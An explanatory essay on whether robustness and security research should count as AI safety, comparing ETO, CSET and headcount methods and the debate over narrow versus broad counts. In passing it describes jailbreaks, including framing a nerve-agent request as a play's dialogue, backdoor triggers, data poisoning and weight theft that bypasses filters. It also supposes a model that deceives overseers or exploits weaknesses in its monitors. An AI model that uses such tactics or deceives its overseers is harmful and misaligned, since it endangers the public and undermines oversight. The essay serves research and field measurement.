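# Should robustness and security research be counted as AI safety?

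## The research in question and how fields are counted

AI safety is a young, loosely bounded field of research on keeping artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Robustness research studies why machine-learning models fail on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, and how to prevent it. Security research protects models against tampering and theft. Both produce many papers, and people who measure AI safety disagree about how many of them to count. A 2025 headcount found about 600 people, in full-time equivalents, working on technical AI safety. *Still a drop in the bucket*, a summary of publication data from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), reports about 45,000 AI safety articles released between 2018 and 2023. The 600 would have had to write 75 articles each to produce that total, so most of the articles must come from researchers whom the headcount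 left out. ETO's definition of AI safety explicitly includes robustness research.

### Five bodies of work

The best-known robustness research concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model get them wrong, often by a change too small for a person to notice. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs so slightly that they looked the same as before, and an image classifier then labelled them all "ostrich". The photographs included a school bus and a fluffy white dog (Toner and Acharya, 2022, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*). Physical objects can be altered too. Toner and Acharya give the example of small stickers that make a vision system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Researchers in this area invent attacks, train models to withstand them and measure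 adversarial robustness, which is how well a model keeps working when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail.

A model that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. Researchers in certified robustness try to improve on testing by providing a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated size can alter a model's output on a given input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, built a classifier with such guarantees for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. The classifier correctly labeled about 49% of the test images with a guarantee that no change up to a fixed size could alter the label. That size was small, roughly enough to move a single pixel halfway from black to white. At six times the size, the share fell to 12%.

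Language models have their own version of this problem, called jailbreaking. Developers train the models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions to make a nerve agent. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway, perhaps by presenting the request as dialogue for a play. Jailbreak defence is work on safeguards against such inputs. One example is a second, smaller model that screens each message for questions about nerve agents, however disguised, and blocks the message before the main model can answer.

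Out-of-distribution detection deals mostly with inputs that nobody has tampered with. It aims to recognise inputs unlike those a model was trained on, so that the model can abstain or raise an alarm. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) give the example of a medical model that confidently diagnoses difficult cases it should refer to a doctor. They also fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which returned a digit with 91% confidence. A model's confidence is too high on both normal and strange inputs, but it tends to be lower on the strange ones, so their method flags inputs for which confidence falls below a threshold set by the operator. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the subfield's name and describes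 the method as still hard to beat.

Model security means protecting a model, its training data and its weights (the numbers it acquires in training) against poisoning, backdoors, copying and theft. Poisoning means planting bad examples in the training data. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that only a particular trigger sets off. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes a facial recognition system that controls entry to a building and works properly, except that it admits anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. Theft of the weights matters because a thief can run the model without the filters that its developer put around it.

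These areas overlap. A jailbreak is arguably an adversarial example made of words, and one group of papers that Toner and Acharya examined covers adversarial examples, poisoning, backdoors and some work on using AI for cybersecurity. Counting one area but not its neighbour would therefore mean splitting up closely related research.

### Threat models and the worst case

Most of this work assumes an attacker, and a threat model describes what that attacker wants, knows and can do. In much of the literature on adversarial examples, the attacker wants a wrong label, knows everything about the network and may alter an image only by a small total amount. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues object that few real attackers fit this description. Someone writing malware wants a detector to miss it, and has no reason to make it nearly identical to a harmless program. Someone trying to get a film past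 a copyright filter can rotate the picture. Many attackers can't see inside the system and have to learn about it by sending inputs and observing the outputs. In a jailbreak, the attacker wants a particular piece of dangerous help and may type anything. A search for paper titles containing "adversarial robustness" can therefore return papers on defenses against attackers who have almost nothing in common.

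An attacker also changes what counts as failure. Engineers ordinarily test a model on a sample of typical inputs and report how often it errs, which measures average performance. But if even one permitted input in a billion makes the model fail, an attacker will look for that input and use it, so the relevant measure is worst-case performance.

A model can tolerate heavy random noise and still fail on much smaller distortions chosen to fool it. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, yet the model still labelled 51% correctly. Distortions chosen to fool the model reduced its accuracy to zero, though they were only about a sixteenth as large. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, similarly found that a network with an error rate of about 1% on ordinary digits misclassified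 89.4% of the digits they had altered to fool it. In this early experiment, training on random noise of the same size gave almost no protection, leaving the error rate on altered digits between 86% and 90%. Training on adversarial examples lowered it to 17.9%.

Rare natural events don't fit neatly under either measure. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues list stop signs that a self-driving car should ignore, such as one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Nobody chose these inputs to cause a crash, but they are so unusual that a model could fail on all of them and still have an excellent average.

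### From image classifiers to language models

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the phrase "adversarial examples" in December 2013. They were surprised to find that an image altered to fool one network would often fool another with a different design or different training pictures, which suggested that the fault lay in how such networks learn rather than in a single model. Making each example required a slow search. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the examples work because many tiny changes, one to each pixel, can add up to a large change in the output. They also introduced a one-step method fast enough to produce new examples throughout training. Their paper became the usual citation for the subject and had been cited more than 6,000 times by the time Toner and Acharya wrote.

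The robustness literature that Toner and Acharya mapped contains almost nothing from before 2014. It grew slowly from about 2015 and rapidly from around 2017. Some of this work came from a cycle in which researchers published a defence, others broke it with a stronger attack, and another paper followed. Cohen and colleagues call this a "cat-and-mouse game" and present certified robustness as an attempt to escape it. Toner and Acharya raise the possibility that the prestige of adversarial examples drew researchers away from related problems.

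From 2023, attention shifted towards language models. Publication counts give indirect but fairly strong evidence of this. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to sort 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and labelled 2,328 of them AI safety. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic at those conferences from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, overtook it in 2023. From 2019 to 2026, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and safeguards together account for 485 papers, compared with 298 for adversarial robustness. The sorting found only 114 safety papers of any kind from before 2023, so at least 371 of those 485 must be from 2023 or later. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* also reports more than 130,000 English-language articles on large language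 models between 2019 and 2024, with growth of 886% over that period.

The older research continues alongside the new. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces its subject with a picture of a panda that a network mislabels after a tiny change to the image, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) builds on the smoothing technique that Cohen and colleagues used. According to ETO's *Adversarial machine learning*, a page of publication statistics by country, output in the field from American organisations fell by 9% between 2019 and 2024, while output from Chinese organisations rose by 105%.

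### Two families of catastrophic risk

Much of the argument about what to count comes from people concerned about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. They usually have two kinds of danger in mind.

In cases of misuse, a person uses an AI system to do something terrible. Hendrycks and colleagues mention research on novel weapons, cyberattacks and social manipulation. The system may work just as the user wants, and its help is the problem. In cases of loss of control, which need not involve a malicious user, the AI system itself acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they cannot correct it or shut it down.

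Robustness plays a different role in misuse than in loss of control. In misuse, a hostile human tries to get round the safeguards on a capable model. In loss of control, the model itself may find the weakness, which may lie in a helper model, meaning one used to train, judge or monitor another. A filter that stops questions about nerve agents could be very valuable against misuse but do little about a system that deceives its overseers. It's much less clear how protection against the ostrich trick helps with either problem.

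Some techniques might serve both. Hendrycks and colleagues want detectors of unusual inputs partly because malicious users have reason to try novel strategies, which a detector could flag for human review. They also want models to signal their uncertainty accurately, because people who can't tell when to overrule a machine may defer to it too much and cede control. These aims don't establish whether the detectors and signals built so far are good enough for these jobs.

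### Three ways to size a field

One method is to run a classifier over a large collection of papers. ETO began by defining AI safety research as work on ensuring that AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects. Under the definition, robustness research on adversarial inputs, distribution shift (a difference between training conditions and real ones) and corrupted data ordinarily counts. Staff at ETO's parent body, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), marked articles as inside or outside the definition. ETO then wrote simple rules, many of them based on keywords, and kept those that were right for at least 74% of the articles they labeled. It used these rules to roughly label a much larger set of articles, then trained a model on those labels to sort all the English-language AI articles in its collection. ETO describes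 the definition as "broad by design" and its totals as estimates.

The same method gives a very different result under a different definition. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to sort papers into four categories, including one for safety in the sense of "frontier & misalignment" and another for truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI. A paper on reliable image classifiers can easily fall under reliability and so not count as safety. Work on adversarial examples was already plentiful in 2021, but the model classified only 31 of that year's 4,674 papers as safety.

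Toner and Acharya used a second method, based on citations. CSET's Map of Science groups papers into clusters according to which papers cite which. They searched it for clusters where at least 5% of papers contained a keyword from their list and at least half the papers were about AI, and found 42. They read titles to discard irrelevant clusters, sampled papers from the remaining 13, and kept the eight in which at least 40% of the sample looked relevant to safety. Those eight held 15,197 papers, of which 6,154, or about 40%, were in the three robustness clusters. Toner and Acharya decided how to count robustness before the search, when they chose topics and keywords. They made robustness one of three topics and included "adversarial example" as a keyword, but left out "distributional shift" because researchers all over machine learning use the term. Their robustness total therefore leans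 towards work on deliberate attacks and probably under-represents work on unfamiliar inputs.

The third method counts people. The compiler lists organisations, estimates how many staff at each work on AI safety and adds up the numbers. The compiler applies the rule about robustness when choosing which organisations to list. The 2025 headcount included several small AI security companies, and one of its categories covered adversarial robustness and jailbreaks. Most of the robustness and security work it missed was at organisations that don't present themselves as concerned with AI safety. For example, it would not count a university group that works on certified robustness all year but calls itself a computer vision laboratory.

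## The case for counting all of it

People who count all robustness and security research as AI safety use "safe" as they would for other machines. A safe lift doesn't hurt its passengers, even when someone overloads it. Similarly, AI systems have to work when hospitals buy new scanners, snow covers road signs or people try to make them fail. On this view, attacks and unfamiliar inputs are part of the conditions of use, so research on withstanding them is safety research, whatever the researcher thinks about catastrophes.

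### A definition, clause by clause

ETO has turned this view into a definition that annotators can apply to papers. The definition covers work focused on getting AI systems to do their intended job under real-world conditions, with few harmful side effects, and includes rules for each phrase.

The definition covers robustness through its clause about real-world conditions. ETO reasons that a system's training data and laboratory scores may not reflect how it performs in a particular application. The data may differ, the job may demand something else, or somebody may feed the system malicious inputs. Attacks and unfamiliar inputs can both make a system perform differently in use than in the laboratory, so the definition gives no reason to count work on one and leave out the other.

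"Intended functions" is hard to apply because developers rarely write down everything they want. Unless there is evidence otherwise, ETO's annotators assume that nobody intends a system to do things a reasonable outsider would condemn. So a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian has failed at its intended function, even if its developers never specified that it shouldn't.

For side effects, the definition includes small harms, but the harm must result directly from what a deployed system does. An article on how mass deployment of AI might eventually destabilise some governments therefore falls outside it.

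"Focused on" excludes papers that mention safety only in passing, such as an unrelated article that ends with a short impact assessment. It also excludes papers on new training methods that make models more accurate in general, although ETO grants that accuracy is generally relevant to robustness. ETO borrows its definition of "AI systems" from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The definition covers any machine-based system whose predictions, recommendations or decisions can influence its environment, so it includes spam filters as well as the most capable chatbots.

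"Research" includes reviews and commentary but ordinarily leaves out research agendas and studies of the field itself. Oddly, this means that some documents people cite to settle what AI safety is, including two discussed below, would probably not count as AI safety research.

ETO ordinarily counts research on explainability, bias, alignment, and the monitoring and control of AI systems as AI safety, alongside the robustness topics. It excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, as well as research that uses AI to address an existing safety problem in another domain, such as crime or computer network intrusions. Papers that base their value on improved benchmark scores are less likely to count, and annotators leave out articles whose subject or argument is unclear.

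Three invented papers show how this works. The first presents a new way to train an image classifier so that altered pictures no longer fool it. It is the easiest of the three to classify, since the list names adversarial inputs. An annotator might still hesitate, because such papers often use a higher score on a standard robustness benchmark as evidence, and ETO's rule about benchmarks makes no exception for them.

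The second paper presents a neural network that monitors a company's network traffic for intruders. ETO's rules exclude it because people were breaking into networks long before anyone used AI to catch them. The rules would include a paper on how intruders could disguise their traffic to evade that same neural network, and how to prevent it, because its subject would be an AI system failing under attack. ETO thus counts research on protecting AI, but not research on using AI to protect something else.

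The third paper describes a filter that keeps questions about nerve agents from reaching a chatbot. ETO's list doesn't mention jailbreaks, but a reasonable outsider would condemn a chatbot that helped with nerve agents, so helping counts as a failure, and the filter is a way of controlling the system. Chemical weapons, like network intrusions, are a problem that exists independently of AI, but the filter restrains what an AI system does, unlike the intrusion detector, which looks for what human intruders do. The paper therefore probably counts as AI safety, though the argument is less direct than for the first paper.

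### Why robustness made the list of unsolved problems

Hendrycks and colleagues define machine-learning safety as research aimed at making the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme events. They divide it into four areas. Robustness means withstanding hazards, and monitoring means spotting them. Alignment means giving systems objectives that match human values, which are hard to specify. Systemic safety covers the environment in which people run these systems, including the security of the computers and the judgement of the institutions in charge.

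Hendrycks and colleagues' first reason for including robustness is that rare events can do enormous damage. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and set off a feedback loop that, they say, wiped a trillion dollars off the value of stocks in minutes. Companies have some incentive to make their systems robust, but little to prepare for events that nobody has experienced. Hendrycks and colleagues expect future systems to operate in larger and more tightly connected environments, where extreme events will be more common. They want those systems to be more robust than people are, since groups of people coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and with COVID-19.

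They also point out that organisations use neural networks to detect malware and intruders, and that these detectors are useless if an attacker can get round them. At the time of writing, defences were struggling to keep pace with attacks.

Finally, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no single area is sufficient. Even a system with exactly the right objectives could misread an event unlike anything in its training, or someone could attack it or take over the software it runs on. Robustness also matters within alignment, because a system trained to score well on a learned measure of human values may learn to exploit errors in that measure, much as an attacker exploits errors in an image classifier. They picture the four areas as stacked slices of Swiss cheese, each covering some of the holes in the others.

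These are all reasons to think the problem matters. They would hold even if every published defence had failed, so they can't show that the existing papers have made anything safer. That may not matter much to someone measuring effort, since medical researchers who study an incurable disease are still doing medical research.

Hendrycks and colleagues would also count the hypothetical intrusion detector that ETO leaves out. Under systemic safety, they call for machine learning that detects intruders and finds and repairs flaws in code. They reason that an attacker could seize control of an AI system through the ordinary software it runs alongside, and that some models are too dangerous to spread and need to be kept on secure computers. "Count all of it" therefore has at least two versions, which disagree about whether to include a good deal of security research.

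Counting a topic as safety research is different from recommending it. In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues rate twelve problems for importance, neglectedness and tractability. They give only adversarial robustness the lowest mark for neglectedness, which they reserve for the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, and they give it the middle mark for importance. Machine learning for cybersecurity gets the top mark for both neglectedness and tractability. They add that a heavily researched topic can still have neglected areas, such as defence against unforeseen attacks. So a person could accept their whole list and still advise a new researcher to work on something other than standard adversarial examples.

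### What the early lists included

The field's history also gives the inclusive view some support, though it is limited. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), one of the field's early research agendas, covers accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It sorts them by where the design went wrong. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective, or the objective may be right but impractical to check often. Even with a good objective, the system may act badly because it learned from too little data or the wrong data.

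That last group includes robustness to distributional shift, one of the five concrete problems Amodei and colleagues describe. They illustrate it with a cleaning robot trained in a factory. In an office, it might use chemicals that are far too harsh, or try to wash a pet with soap. A more serious example is an automated agent that wrongly but confidently concludes that a region needs more electricity, and overloads the grid. Amodei and colleagues want a model to perform well often on unfamiliar inputs and to know when it is performing badly. The second goal is very close to what researchers now call out-of-distribution detection. They also thought that researchers could discuss accidents productively without mentioning superintelligent machines, and that mentioning them could lead to needless speculation.

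The five problems do not include attacks. Amodei and colleagues put security in a separate list of "related problems", together with privacy, fairness, abuse, transparency and policy. By their definitions, security concerns attacks on a legitimate system, as when a criminal fools a face recogniser, while abuse concerns attacks carried out with a system the criminal controls. The agenda therefore supports counting work on unfamiliar inputs much more strongly than work on adversarial examples. The omission should not be given too much weight, however, because the same secondary list includes transparency, which they describe as understanding what complicated systems are doing. Transparency is now a core safety topic under the name of interpretability, even in counts that define safety much more narrowly than ETO does.

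Attacks moved onto the main list seventeen months later, when Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) at the AI company DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments for learning agents. The paper divided safety problems into specification and robustness, and the problems it tested included robustness to distributional shift and to adversaries.

In September 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind divided AI safety into specification (defining what a system should do), robustness, and assurance (monitoring and controlling it in use). CSET credits this division as one source of the categories in Toner and Acharya's study. The other was a list of topics from a fellowship that Open Philanthropy, a funder, ran as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. CSET's description of robustness covers adversarial examples, poisoned training data and accidental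 failures on unfamiliar inputs.

Robustness was already an established category of AI safety research when Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their agenda. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes that agenda as wider than the 2016 one because it adds questions about monitoring and systemic effects.

Safety researchers at a leading laboratory included robustness in AI safety themselves, which is good evidence that outsiders didn't attach it later to borrow the field's prestige. But those researchers were choosing problems worth working on, and a heading in their 2018 list doesn't show that each of the thousands of papers that later fell under it is safety research.

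### A review of 383 papers

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases, Web of Science and Scopus, in November 2023. They looked for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and a term for some stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by starting from 11 influential papers and following citations.

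They then screened titles and abstracts, and read the full text of the remaining papers. They dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, papers whose stated motivation didn't include a clear need for safe AI, and papers too specific to one application to be useful more widely. That left 383 papers, about one in seven.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh labelled these papers with eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, with 110 papers. Adversarial attacks had 49 and shifting data had 47. These three types account for 206 of the 475 labels, or 43%. A paper could have more than one label, so these labels could cover anywhere from 110 to 206 separate papers, or 29% to 54% of the sample. The smallest category, undesirable behaviour, had 20 papers, including those that directly discuss existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.

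The 43% is a poor guide to the field because "robust" was one of the search terms. The sample also includes few preprints and leaves out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where some of the people most worried about catastrophe publish, a limitation Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. The search term and these gaps probably both raise the share of robustness research.

Their screening does support a more modest claim, that at least some researchers who study noise, attacks or shifting data think of themselves as working on safety. They kept a paper only if they judged that its authors had given the need for safe AI as a motivation, and at least 110 papers on these topics passed that test.

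Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's main argument concerns the effects of treating AI safety as the prevention of existential catastrophe. They fear that this framing excludes researchers who care about safety but came to it by another route. It could also mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe to resist safety measures in general. They prefer to see AI safety as a continuation of the safety engineering developed for aircraft, medicines and computer networks. They would still include existential risk, which they call a significant area of research and policy debate.

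These worries are plausible, but a review of published papers can't test them, since it only shows who wrote about safety and misses anyone the label put off. The argument is also about who should feel welcome in the field. A university could welcome certified-robustness researchers to its AI safety centre and still list them separately when a funder asks how many people work on catastrophic risk.

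### Isn't this just good engineering?

The obvious objection is that a definition this broad includes ordinary quality control. Every engineer wants a product to work in real conditions without unpleasant side effects. If that is enough, then a team that gets a translation app to handle new slang is doing AI safety, and the term no longer distinguishes safety research from other engineering.

One reply is that ETO's definition has limits. It leaves out general improvements in accuracy, requires that the work address safety directly and excludes doubtful cases. These rules work well enough for a paper on faster training, but less well for generalisation, meaning how well a model handles inputs it didn't see in training. ETO lists generalisation among the robustness topics that ordinarily count. Yet Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's team on safe and robust AI, called it the fundamental challenge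 "that all of machine learning is tackling at the moment" in the interview *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). If he is right, ETO's definition includes some work on generalisation and excludes the rest, and two careful annotators could easily disagree about whether a given paper counts.

A bolder reply accepts the charge but denies that it is an objection. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that people ask for bridges rather than "safe bridges", because they take the safety for granted. Wiblin and Harris make the same comparison when they introduce Kohli's views, noting that no one gives a separate team the job of keeping a bridge standing. Kohli's research included building an automated adversary that searches for a model's worst failures, so that developers can find rare ones before release. This is quality control, and it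 is also what one would want before putting a model in charge of something dangerous.

I find this persuasive as advice to engineers, but it makes AI safety researchers hard to count. If safety is inseparable from building AI that works, there are nearly as many AI safety researchers as AI researchers. Wiblin and Harris report that Stuart Russell, co-author of the most popular AI textbook, has suggested that on this view it may be time to retire the term "AI safety research". That would be consistent, but it would mean giving up on estimating the field's size.

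The inclusive view therefore needs limits, but the ones it has concern subject matter and ignore how much is at stake. It counts a defence for an app that sorts holiday photos as much as a defence for the controller of a power grid, although Amodei and colleagues noted that systems which only make recommendations usually have less scope to cause harm than systems that act directly on the world. A supporter of the inclusive view can answer that a technique first tried on holiday photos may later protect the grid, and that it's hard to know in advance which techniques will. Whether robustness methods transfer in this way is an empirical question, and someone who cares mainly about catastrophe has good reason to ask for evidence before counting the photo app.

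## The case for counting only work aimed at catastrophic risk

People who favour a narrow count want to use it to measure how neglected the risk of catastrophe is, so they include only people who are trying to reduce that risk. Someone who makes a photo app harder to fool may be doing useful work, but isn't trying to prevent a catastrophe.

### What the number is for

Suppose a charity is deciding whether to fund research on a malaria vaccine. It needs to know how many people already work on one, because the tenth researcher on a problem usually adds more than the ten-thousandth. The total number of biologists wouldn't help, even though vaccine researchers use biology. Many estimates of the size of the AI safety field are meant to inform the same kind of decision. They come largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out where money and work do the most good.

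In 2016 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described driving past company offices on the edge of a city. He said that any one of those companies, perhaps one planning a publicity campaign for a razor blade, had more resources than humanity was spending on AI safety. Gavin Leech, a leading critic of narrow counts, quotes this passage in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) and says that such claims helped convince him to work on the problem. He now thinks they underestimate the resources going to AI safety, because they leave out relevant academic research. But he still accepts the main conclusion people draw from them, that the field is tiny beside the effort to make AI more capable and highly neglected for its importance.

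The argument from neglect is incomplete, however, because the value of one more researcher depends on how much of the problem other people will solve, whatever their reasons. If a computer vision laboratory trying to win a benchmark competition discovered how to keep powerful AI systems under control, the charity could spend its money elsewhere. Leaving such laboratories out of the count therefore assumes that they rarely make discoveries like this by accident.

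### Solving a problem by accident

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, defended that belief in a comment on Leech's post. He thought alignment probably requires focused attention, and he expected "research done by people who are trying to do something else" to contribute little to some of the core problems. He guessed that researchers connected with effective altruism did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. He also gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right that academics in neighbouring areas contribute on a similar scale.

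A narrow count can be a good approximation even if 30% of the value comes from work it leaves out. Suppose 100 people aim to prevent catastrophe and 1,000 others do related research. If the 100 produce 70% of the value, the whole group achieves as much as about 143 people working to prevent catastrophe. A count of 100 is then 30% too low, while a count of 1,100 is nearly eight times the right figure. The narrow count is closer, as a ratio, as long as the 100 produce more than about 30% of the value. If they produce only 10%, the broad count is nearly right and the narrow count is a tenth of the right figure.

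Much therefore depends on Shlegeris's 70%, for which he had little evidence. He said it was hard to judge what would have happened without either group. He also belonged to the community whose work he was rating, while Leech declared being a doctoral student as a conflict of interest.

Leech had offered a short list of academic ideas that help with alignment. It included inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's goals from their behaviour, and adversarial training, which came out of robustness research. Shlegeris counted nine such contributions over two decades. He noted that Leech had credited researchers aiming at the problem with two more important ones in 2019 alone. Leech answered that he had listed only what he happened to come across. A proper comparison would need a systematic search of both literatures, with judges who didn't know which group had written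 each paper.

Another commenter argued that research on a neighbouring problem might keep missing the main one. Formal methods prove that a program meets a specification, but nobody has a specification for "doesn't manipulate us". Certified robustness has the same limitation, since researchers can guarantee only properties they can write down, such as a photograph keeping its label when its pixels change slightly. Researchers could strengthen such guarantees for years without getting closer to specifying the property that matters for loss of control, so someone worried about that risk would have more reason to work on the missing specification.

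*The role of academia in AI safety* argues, by contrast, that the field needs experts in machine learning rather than volunteers, and that "without academia this will not get done". That is a good reason to recruit academics, but a weaker reason to count the work of those who haven't joined. Solving the problem may require both expertise and focused attention, and a specialist in image classifiers can have the expertise without ever applying it to catastrophic risk.

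### Zoologists and farm animals

A commenter who agreed with Shlegeris drew an analogy to animal welfare. Universities employ huge numbers of people to study animals, and some of their research is relevant to whether animals are sentient or how farms should treat them, but the commenter wrote that it would be "weird" to conclude that animal welfare isn't neglected. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address global problems, has estimated that between $10 million and $100 million goes to helping the more than 100 billion animals killed for food each year. Adding the budgets of zoology departments would make that figure much larger, but a donor couldn't use it to judge how many people are trying to improve the animals' lives.

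The analogy shows that a large literature on a related subject doesn't by itself make a problem crowded. But it may make robustness research seem less relevant to catastrophic risk than it is. A zoologist who tracks migrating birds isn't working on any part of the farming problem, whereas a researcher who makes classifiers harder to fool is working on a technical fault that could also affect the filters and monitors around a dangerous model.

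Research on ageing, an example in 80,000 Hours' guide to comparing problems, may be a closer comparison. Little money goes directly to preventing the causes of ageing, but a great deal goes to biomedical research, which answers related questions and develops better methods. 80,000 Hours thinks most progress against ageing probably comes from this indirect effort.

Even so, it usually counts only direct effort when it scores how neglected a problem is. It accounts for indirect effort in a separate solvability score, because if most of the useful work happens indirectly, a large increase in direct work won't speed up the solution as much. This is a coherent defense of a narrow count, provided the solvability score is adjusted for indirect effort. Someone who relies on the neglectedness score without that adjustment will overestimate what a new researcher can add.

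Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours told Leech that most problems receive indirect help, so counting it would lower the priority of AI safety only if AI safety received more of it than other problems. He expected counting it to matter more for fields that look very small. It might make AI safety look less neglected relative to climate change, but not relative to other very small fields. Leech replied that the absolute level of help matters too, because people planning safety research need to know whether thousands of academics are about to join the field.

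### Trying to help and being reliable

A conceptual argument for the narrow count is based on the distinction between what a system is trying to do and how well it does it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, drew this distinction in 2018 and repeated it on the podcast AXRP (2021). He calls a system aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do". His usual example of a misaligned system is one that wants a world full of paperclips when humanity wants to flourish.

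Christiano compares an aligned system to a well-meaning human assistant. An assistant who buys apples because she thinks her employer likes them is aligned, even if the employer prefers oranges. Learning more about her employer's tastes would make her a better assistant, but not a more aligned one.

On this definition, much robustness research improves a system's ability rather than its alignment. The classifier that labelled a school bus an ostrich had no hostile aim. Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that washes a pet with soap, and such a robot might be trying to please its owner. Supporters of the distinction regard motivation as the urgent part of the problem. They expect that a system trying to help will still make mistakes, but think it is much less likely to cause human extinction than a system with other aims.

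The distinction is useful, but it doesn't justify leaving robustness out of a count of work on catastrophic risk, because some errors by aligned systems could be catastrophic. Christiano himself acknowledges that an aligned system might build an unaligned one by mistake.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system has made an error or has the wrong motive. A system might learn people's goals from their behaviour but make bad assumptions about how people behave, and so end up with goals that nobody holds. It could be mistaken about what people want, or it could be pursuing something else. Christiano concedes that his definition is imprecise, partly because it isn't clear how to apply words such as "intention" to an AI system. If the system's model of human goals fails only in unfamiliar situations, robustness researchers study that kind of fault.

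A jailbroken chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent could count as aligned with its user. A count limited to alignment could therefore also omit much of the work against misuse, one of the two main kinds of catastrophic risk.

Christiano's distinction supports giving alignment its own heading. But he doesn't claim that alignment obviously matters more than other safety problems, and he has said people shouldn't use a definition to settle research priorities by stealth.

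Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett argue in *PSA* that almost nobody works on making sure that superintelligent systems share human values or follow human instructions. They name the Alignment Research Center, which works on an approach of Christiano's, probably a newly announced group called Sequent, and some scattered individuals. They say most other AI safety researchers do indirect work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, assessing risks, developing ways to control AI systems or advising on policy. Their list would exclude jailbreak researchers, but also many people whom ordinary narrow counts include. The number of "people working on the problem" can therefore vary greatly depending on whether the problem is alignment or catastrophe.

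### How narrow counts word their rules

Seb Farquhar's 2018 estimate of spending on AI safety counts work partly by its motive. Leech quotes his total as $9.09 million, with a footnote that excludes anyone working on verification, control, auditing, transparency and similar topics "for other reasons". Certified robustness is a form of verification, so a certificate for image classifiers would count if concern about advanced AI had motivated the work, but not if an interest in computer vision had. Because Farquhar doesn't exclude any topic outright, a reader can't reconstruct his total from a list of subjects.

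80,000 Hours used looser wording. In 2017 it estimated that fewer than 100 people were working on "how to make AI safe", which, read literally, could include anyone trying to stop a self-driving car from misreading a stop sign. Research on adversarial examples was already growing quickly by then, so the estimate is plausible only if it left out most of the people doing that research. In 2019 the organisation wrote that less than $50 million a year went to "the field of AI safety or work specifically targeting global catastrophic biorisks". "Specifically" applies only to the biorisk work, so someone who read the sentence out of context could reasonably assume that the figure included grants for robustness research.

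The January 2023 headcount *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* is clearer. "Existential risk" rules out a defence meant only to protect a photo app, and "directly" makes it hard to include a general method that somebody else might later use on a dangerous system. A team that blocks requests for help with biological weapons has a much better claim to be counted, even if it uses techniques from ordinary robustness research.

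Some counts rely on membership of a community. Leech grouped together work at a handful of safety organisations, on the safety teams of AI companies and by independent researchers, and estimated that perhaps a third of it took place at universities. He listed several overlapping measures of the group's size. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and he knew of 37 who worked on the subject full time. An annual review of the 2019 literature covered about 110 researchers. A database called AI Watch listed 778 people, but Leech warned that many of them were inactive or worked on other risks. All these figures describe roughly the same community, but the largest is 21 times the smallest.

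Membership is easier to check than motive, but it favours people the compiler already knows, so a narrow count can miss people who meet its own rule. The compiler of a 2022 estimate of about 400 people later gave newer figures on the Effective Altruism Forum. He added that safety research had probably grown faster in universities than in new organisations linked to effective altruism, so the true number could be much higher.

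### Judging work by its author's reasons

Critics object that judging work by its motive excludes some useful research and includes some that is useless. Leech points to Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which worked on many relevant topics without mentioning alignment or artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks). A strict test of motive might exclude the whole centre. The same test would fully count a year that a worried researcher spent on a method that failed.

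The second half of this objection is weak if the count measures effort, because a funder who wants to know how many people are trying to prevent catastrophe should include those whose attempts fail. The first half is more serious, because the funder also wants to know how much remains to be done.

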